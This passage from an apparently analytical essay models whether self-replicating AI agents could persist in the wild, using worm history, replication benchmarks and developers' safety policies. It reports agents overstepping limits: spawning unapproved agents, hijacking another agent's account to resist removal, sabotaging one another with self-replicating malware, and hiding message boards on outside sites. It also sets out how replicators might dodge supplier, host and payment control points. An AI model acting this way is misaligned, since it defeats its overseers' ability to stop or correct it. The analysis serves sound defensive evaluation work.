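where d is again the removal rate. Take a computer that costs $48 a day, a set-up cost of $200 and copies that last 30 days on average. If each copy earns $60 a day, R is 1.8 and the population grows. If each earns $50, R is 0.3 and it dies out.

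The copies would also compete with one another for work. If customers spend $1 million a day on work the agents can do, and the copies share it equally, growth stops at about 18,300 copies, when each earns just under $55 a day. These dollar figures are only illustrative.

The calculations still show how much depends on a thin profit margin. A replicator that runs on hijacked machines avoids this problem because c is zero, but it needs security flaws it can exploit on enough machines.

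### GovAI's survey of worm risk

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the research organisation GovAI study how much AI could help with such flaws. They model human attackers who use AI to build worms that destroy or encrypt data, and don't consider AI systems that spread on their own initiative.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck is "elite exploits", their term for attacks that work against widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. The evidence comes largely from 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about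 $10 billion. The attackers could evidently manage the rest once they had the exploits.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the GovAI researchers ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, they had to assume the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

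In the second world, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate calculation, based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the potential damage, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone.

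The sample is very small, and the study divides it further by reporting experts and superforecasters separately. For a group of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. Respondents had also read an earlier version of the report, which may partly explain why they broadly agreed with its authors on the size of the risk. They disagreed sharply about details, such as how willing governments would be to launch a worm. Halstead and Righetti themselves treat the figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

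The forecasts of when AI would reach this level already look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is far better at developing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti don't think the threshold has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model with the same ability would meet it.

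Respondents also assessed two ways to reduce the risk: keeping models closed and safeguarded, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. The median respondent in each group expected both measures to help, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

Elite exploits matter more for the damage a worm does than for how long it lasts. WannaCry had one, but it also had an accidental off switch, which halted the attack after seven hours. Mozi still infects thousands of devices a day by exploiting flaws that date from 2022 or earlier. A replicator needs elite exploits only for well-maintained machines, because old flaws are enough to get into neglected ones. An AI system that could keep developing new elite exploits by itself would be an exception, because patches would not shrink its pool of hosts for long.

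### Agents that carry only text

Some agents could spread without breaking into machines or carrying a model. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw became very popular. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by about 50 kilobytes of text files that describe its character and goals. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model usually runs on its supplier's computers. An agent that copies its text files to another server and starts a second agent there is called a "personality self-replicator".

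At fifty kilobytes, the agent's files are about 130 times the size of Slammer, but only a twenty-millionth of the size of a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. They would take about 0.02 seconds to send at 20 megabits per second. The agent also doesn't have to take a model's weights out of a secure system or get them to run elsewhere, which were two of the hardest tasks for agents in RepliBench. Black and colleagues had already identified this threat in RepliBench, which covered agents that reach their model through a supplier.

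The replicator can be very simple, but only because somebody else provides the intelligence. It depends on a model supplier, a hosting company and a way to pay them. Each can be a control point, and losing any one of them stops a copy unless it finds a replacement.

Suppose the model supplier, the host and the payment company each cut off 5% of the copies per week. The removal rate is then about 15% a week, and if each copy makes 0.1 new ones a week, R is 0.67. But if copies can replace a lost supplier four times out of five, the removal rate falls to 3% and R rises to 3.3. How easily agents can change suppliers may therefore matter more than how well they copy themselves.

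Suppliers would first have to notice the agents. From outside, an agent looks much like any other web service that uses a language model, and one that harms nobody may attract little attention. But a supplier that learned to recognise one copy could probably block many similar copies at once. Even then, anyone who had saved the text files could restart the population, much as people brought back Emotet.

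Sceptics doubt that agents like OpenClaw can act strategically or adapt at all. These agents attracted a lot of hype, and it was often unclear whether apparently spontaneous behaviour came from them or from people prompting them. Many attempts to have agents earn their own money have also failed. These are good reasons to doubt that such agents could sustain themselves in early 2026, but they count less against the idea itself, because a chain letter can spread without any strategy and models keep improving.

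The likely harm is scams, spam and wasted computing power, which is closer to what a computer virus does than to an AI takeover. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect, such agents could eventually switch to open-weight models. No supplier could then cut them off, though they would still need machines able to run the model.

### Malware that calls a language model

Some real malware already depends on a model supplier. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found what it considered the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack. Two programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, used language models to change their behaviour during an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Google had observed several malware families calling its Gemini models while running.

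Reports of this kind need checking. The security company ESET initially mistook a program called PromptLock for an active threat, but NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says it was a prototype built by the university's own researchers.

Calling a model can give malware some ability to adapt, but it doesn't make the malware self-sustaining. The program may still rely on people to spread it, and it loses its ability to adapt if the supplier blocks its requests. In this respect it is more fragile than Slammer, which spread without help from people or an outside supplier.

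The most advanced known operations use AI more like a team of programmers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently engaged in Russian espionage, that used Claude to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, AI agents automatically modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This resembles the stream of new Stration variants, except that AI did much of the programming.

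That comes close to adaptation without human help, but the malware wasn't adapting itself. The agents worked for a group whose human members chose the targets and refined the process. Anthropic says it disrupted this operation and the others in its report, which shows that a model's supplier can interrupt this kind of misuse. The group could presumably continue with another company's model or an open-weight one.

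A control point also helps only if someone uses it in time. In another case in the same report, attackers used one victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks to access AI at someone else's expense. If a supplier took that long on average to cut off each copy of a replicator, and each copy made one new copy a week, R would be 3. At one new copy a month, R would be about 0.7.

### A test with conflicting instructions

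Agents have also written self-replicating code without being asked to, although the clearest example comes from a controlled test. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. A behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the test, but the test ran on virtual machines and each run lasted four hours.

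With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, using increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of the conflicts with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

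This is better evidence of unprompted replication than the overload tests by Zhang and colleagues, because the task didn't call for copies. But the agents used replication to try to win a dispute over a task, and many stopped once they understood the dispute. Their behavior doesn't suggest that spreading was itself their goal.

The test is also unusual because an intelligent opponent tries to remove the code. However, the published results describe how the conflicts ended but not how many copies the code made or how long they survived, so they give no estimate of R.

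Other experiments in the same study point to a possible weakness in populations of AI agents, because agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, agents competing for a shared system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. A population like this could overload its own hosts, as the Morris worm did, and a defence that worked against one copy might work against nearly all of them. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on the same model.

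### Looking for a population in the wild

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of an AI population sustaining itself outside the laboratory, but agents have reportedly done some of the things such a population would have to do.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected public reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. In one, an agent named JARVIS created and deployed a second agent, VISION, without asking for approval, apparently because JARVIS had too much work. This resembles the overload tests. In another, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting, which is a small example of resisting removal. Neither report describes a growing population of agents, and user reports can be hard to verify.

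The July incident at OpenAI involved many more agents. They were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages, and later agents built on what earlier ones had discovered. When OpenAI unknowingly wiped their message board while repairing a system, the agents set up another the same day. The shared notes lasted, but OpenAI itself kept supplying the agents by running more tests. It began to stop the runs on 19 July.

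Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that researchers linked at least 12 more websites to the agents, which had used them as hidden message boards. The messages are not running copies of the agents, so deleting a message doesn't affect whether OpenAI can stop the model.

KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) reports on a group known as swarmchasers, who search the internet for escaped AI systems. But information about failures is incomplete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, notes that the main incident databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest.

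The lack of a confirmed case is much better evidence against a large population of copies than against a small one. Suppose each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance per month of somebody finding and reporting it. Ten copies would have an 89% chance of all going unnoticed for a year, but with 10,000 copies, somebody would almost certainly report at least one within the first month. The chance per copy might be even lower if the copies did no harm and ran on neglected machines.

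## Whether the evaluations measure what persistence depends on

Nobody has confirmed an AI population that sustains itself outside the laboratory, so judgments about how close we are to one rest largely on evaluations of AI agents. The history of worms and botnets can be used to check those evaluations, because it shows which conditions decided whether a replicator lasted.

Slammer, Conficker and Mozi lasted because they found enough neglected machines, people removed them slowly, and they could spread without a control point. Kelihos and Emotet came back because people rebuilt them. Persistence also depends on whether a replicator can cope with machines its makers didn't prepare for. Conficker, for example, couldn't cope with Windows 7.

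The table shows how far the main tests of AI agents measure each of these five conditions. "Measured" means researchers reported a result for the condition itself, and "partly measured" means they tested a simplified version or only one aspect of it.

| Test | Number of neglected machines | Removal rate | Dependence on control points | Repair without people | Unfamiliar machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
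| 2023 ARA tasks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| RepliBench | Not measured | Not measured | Partly measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| SOCK | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Partly measured | Not measured |
| Agent Matrix, shrinking service | Not measured | Partly measured | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Pan and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Partly measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
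| Palisade | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Partly measured |
| Guan and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Measured |
| Zhou and Freeman | Partly measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Measured |

Some of these ratings are debatable. RepliBench gets partial credit for control points because an agent that can obtain a model's weights no longer depends on the model's supplier. Zhou and Freeman tested which kinds of cheap devices can run a model, but not how many of those devices a program could get into. In the Agent Matrix scenario, an automatic process removed copies at a pace the researchers chose, so the results show how agents respond to removal but not how quickly real owners remove software.

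Overall, the tests cover agents' skills much better than their surroundings. The replication tests in Anthropic's first safety policy (2023), for example, covered what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it. Anthropic acknowledged that this made a model passing them much less alarming.

### Why no test of a model can supply R

Suppose each copy of an agent tries *a* machines a day. A share *h* of these machines are vulnerable and able to run the software, and the agent leaves a working copy on a share *s* of those. If *d* is the removal rate, then while most suitable machines are still clean,

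R = a × h × s / d.

Researchers can measure *s* in a laboratory against chosen targets, and they can estimate *a* there with realistic hardware. But *h* and *d* depend mostly on conditions across the internet, namely how many owners neglect their machines and how soon somebody cleans an infected one. The table shows an agent that tries ten machines a day and succeeds on 33% of the suitable ones.

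| Share of machines that are suitable | Removal rate per day | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.33 |

The agent would get the same laboratory score in all four cases, but its population would grow in two and die out in the other two. IBM's researchers found that real viruses were below the threshold in well-protected companies and above it elsewhere.

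A better score can also raise R by only a limited amount. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts in Palisade's test, so becoming more reliable could multiply its R by at most 1.23. By comparison, Conficker's peak infection rates differed a hundredfold between countries.

However, *d* and *h* depend on the model as well as the internet. An agent that resists removal lowers *d*, and one that is better at finding security flaws raises *h*, because more machines are vulnerable to it. The effect on *h* could be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Cybersecurity tests therefore measure part of an agent's ability to enlarge its host pool, but not how many of the machines it could enter would also be able to run it.

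Palisade also published a simulator that converts its success rates into population sizes. According to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, Claude Opus 4.6 would produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours under the best possible conditions, which Palisade stresses is an upper limit. That means doubling about every 53 minutes. If copies spread that fast, each would need to last only an hour and a quarter on average for R to reach 1. The size of the outbreak would then depend mainly on how many weakly protected machines had the hardware to run the model, which the simulator can't determine.

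### Skills that past worms never needed

Several skills the benchmarks test have little to do with how worms survived. Slammer lasted more than ten years without opening an account, renting a server or earning money. It would have failed every RepliBench task on obtaining resources.

This matters because AISI infers from failures on component tasks that a model probably can't replicate, though only "under the model we are considering". The inference works only if every task is necessary for replication. Agents completely failed the identity check in early 2025, which was good evidence that they would struggle to open a bank account. But an agent that runs on hijacked computers doesn't need a bank account, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built got all its computing power from the machines it infected. An agent that can run on an open-weight model also doesn't need to steal a closed model's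 weights.

Few neglected machines can run a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so an agent that relies on one may well have to rent servers and earn the money to pay for them. The resource tasks are therefore a reasonable test of large models, but a poor guide to what small models could do on hijacked machines.

### Short tests of single agents without defenders

The tests also leave out much of what affects survival. The week-long runs by Guan and colleagues were unusually long for this field, but Conficker kept growing for about two years.

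Even if researchers added a realistic removal rate, a week would often be too short to tell a growing population from a shrinking one. Suppose a test starts with 20 copies that last nine days on average, as some of Mozi's did. After a week, the expected number is about 22 if R is 1.1, and 18 or 19 if R is 0.9. Chance alone would typically shift either count by five or six, which is more than the difference between them.

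Most tests also follow one agent and its direct copies. Li and colleagues point out that groups of agents can collude or pass errors to one another in ways that tests of single agents can't predict. For example, replication depends on group size in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where a group of 16 agents dies out while a group of 500 grows. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the abilities of many models working together could be hard to predict.

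Scores can also be too low for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

Testing without defenders makes replication look easier than it would be in practice, but following only one copy for a few hours can make it look harder.

### Early warnings and the case that evaluators fear

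Evaluators can reply that they never set out to estimate R, and that component tests are early warnings. Anthropic wanted the warning to come before a model was dangerous, so in 2023 it chose tasks simpler than real replication and planned to repeat its tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove that it has.

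The formula for R supports this reply, because if *s* is zero, R is zero even on a network of neglected machines. In 2023, no tested agent could set up a model on a rented server, so evaluators could conclude, without knowing the internet's removal rate, that those agents couldn't sustain themselves.

The reply has become weaker as agents have improved. Agents can now complete the whole process against weak targets, so a developer can no longer simply argue that its best models can't replicate. It has to argue that suitable machines are too scarce or that defenders would remove the copies quickly enough, and the tests provide hardly any evidence about either. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with automated AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for that ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

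Evaluators also have good reason to test more than survival. They mostly fear a capable agent that gathers resources and does serious harm, as METR does in its threat model. Software that only survives on old routers is a much smaller problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, one of the most destructive worms in history, caused about $10 billion of damage, which is far below that threshold. An agent that could do harm on that scale would probably have to plan and adapt, and it might need money.

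This justifies testing those skills, but it doesn't justify leaving removal out of the evaluations. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm is either immediate or inevitable because people have no feasible way to remedy it. To judge whether people could remedy the harm from a spreading population of agents, OpenAI would need to know the population's control points and how fast people could remove the copies.

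### Self-replication in developers' safety policies

A test result matters more if a company has promised to act on it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate. A model showed those signs if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

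Anthropic thought that a model at ASL-3 was unlikely to survive in the real world, and intended the extra security mainly to keep people from stealing the weights. Its early guess at the next level, ASL-4, included a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although people could still stop it with a focused effort. Systems able to survive concerted resistance might belong at a higher level still. The distinction between ASL-4 and that higher level resembles the one between software that survives because nobody tries hard to remove it and software that is uncontrollable.

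IAPS's think-tank report *Responsible Scaling* objected that the pass mark for replication was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. The objection is sound, because the pass mark is evidence about *s* but not about *h* or *d*.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the safeguards would no longer become mandatory automatically. Anthropic mentioned autonomous replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention.

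The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains this change. Anthropic had originally made replication a trigger so that it would have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that replication at the levels it first considered didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. That is plausible for a model that passes half of the tasks when nobody opposes it, but the changelog doesn't specify what level of replication would require them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that, apart from the brief mention of replication, the new policy had nothing on scheming, control or models copying themselves out of the company.

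The July 2026 version has no threshold for replication. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. Anthropic gives no separate reason in the changelog for leaving replication out. Its general reason for the 2026 rewrite was that if one company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. The sabotage threshold covers some of the same concerns as the old replication trigger. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a model could do damage without copying itself.

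OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its framework had covered replication under a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI then split up. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, where a model that crosses a threshold requires safeguards. Replication moved to a new group of "research" categories, for which OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI said it moved replication there because the threat models weren't mature enough for the closer scrutiny of a tracked category. It said it might make replication a tracked category later.

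OpenAI's updated system for evaluating AI risks gave replication its own category, but with weaker obligations. Some news coverage gave nearly the opposite impression. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding a category for models that could self-replicate, and Fortune (2025) reported praise for a stronger emphasis on the threat.

Independent reviewers disagreed about the move. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that the threat was clearly mature enough to track, because autonomy was advancing quickly and the new RepliBench results showed that models were close to replicating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more positive about the new research categories. RepliBench is good evidence that the abilities were improving, but it did little to help OpenAI work out how long a population of agents would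 last and what harm it would do, which the threat model was missing.

OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow. It includes surviving, copying, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if the model does so without using abilities from a tracked category. An agent that broke into computers to spread would therefore fall largely under the tracked category of cybersecurity. But the cybersecurity thresholds focus on attacks against reasonably well-defended targets and on automatically finding and exploiting important flaws, so an agent that spread only through unprotected television boxes might not reach them.

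According to the companies' own documents, Anthropic removed its automatic trigger in October 2024 and OpenAI reclassified replication in April 2025. These dates don't support the claim in Live in the Future that both companies relaxed their rules in near lockstep with the rise in Palisade's success rates from 6% to 81%, because that rise is measured from a May 2025 model. But the article is right that replication alone wouldn't trigger stricter safeguards under OpenAI's 2025 framework or Anthropic's 2026 policy.

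OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, and the highest gives the example of a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". This example is more relevant to persistence than a test without defenders, but OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory and doesn't specify how it would measure this ability.

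Hacking has since become the more urgent concern. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* pointed to the recent break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached it. Stricter safeguards against hacking also make it harder for an agent to spread by breaking into machines, even if OpenAI doesn't track replication separately.

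### Published proposals for better measurements

AISI has called for tests of the complete process in environments with realistic security, but it considers such tests difficult because real systems are complex. It describes its ControlArena project, which simulates conditions inside an AI laboratory, as a first step. This work should give better estimates of how often an agent could escape a well-guarded developer, but it would reveal little about neglected devices in people's homes.

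Other proposals would run the tests for longer. For agents that copy only a few text files and use someone else's model, researchers could check whether an agent keeps itself running for about a week, how often it tries to, and whether it makes further copies after the first. A week is too short to estimate R reliably, but it would give hosting companies and model suppliers some time to notice the agent and cut it off. If they tried to cut it off during a test, researchers could see how much the agent depends on them.

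Li and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards for safety benchmarks, because differences in what researchers measure make results hard to compare. They also found that most benchmarks test external dangers, such as malicious instructions, and far fewer test what an agent might do on its own initiative. Better reporting wouldn't produce more tests of the second kind, but it would make clearer which results measure ability and which measure inclination.

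Live in the Future proposes that governments require developers to publish their replication results for the most powerful models, with independent verification. Outsiders could then check companies' claims about what their models can do, but would still lack the numbers that depend on the internet.

Monitoring could supply some of those numbers. Hosting companies could look for servers that frequently call language models, suppliers could look for requests from self-copying agents, and payment companies could look for accounts that agents control. Zhou and Freeman suggest watching for transfers of several gigabytes between household devices. These proposals are mainly meant for defence, but the same records could show how many copies exist and how long each one lasts.

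Botnet researchers already collect such figures, as they did for Mozi and Conficker, but the figures are only a rough guide to AI replicators. Owners might act sooner against a copy that sends gigabytes of data and slows its host than they do against Mozi, while an agent that can repair itself might last longer.
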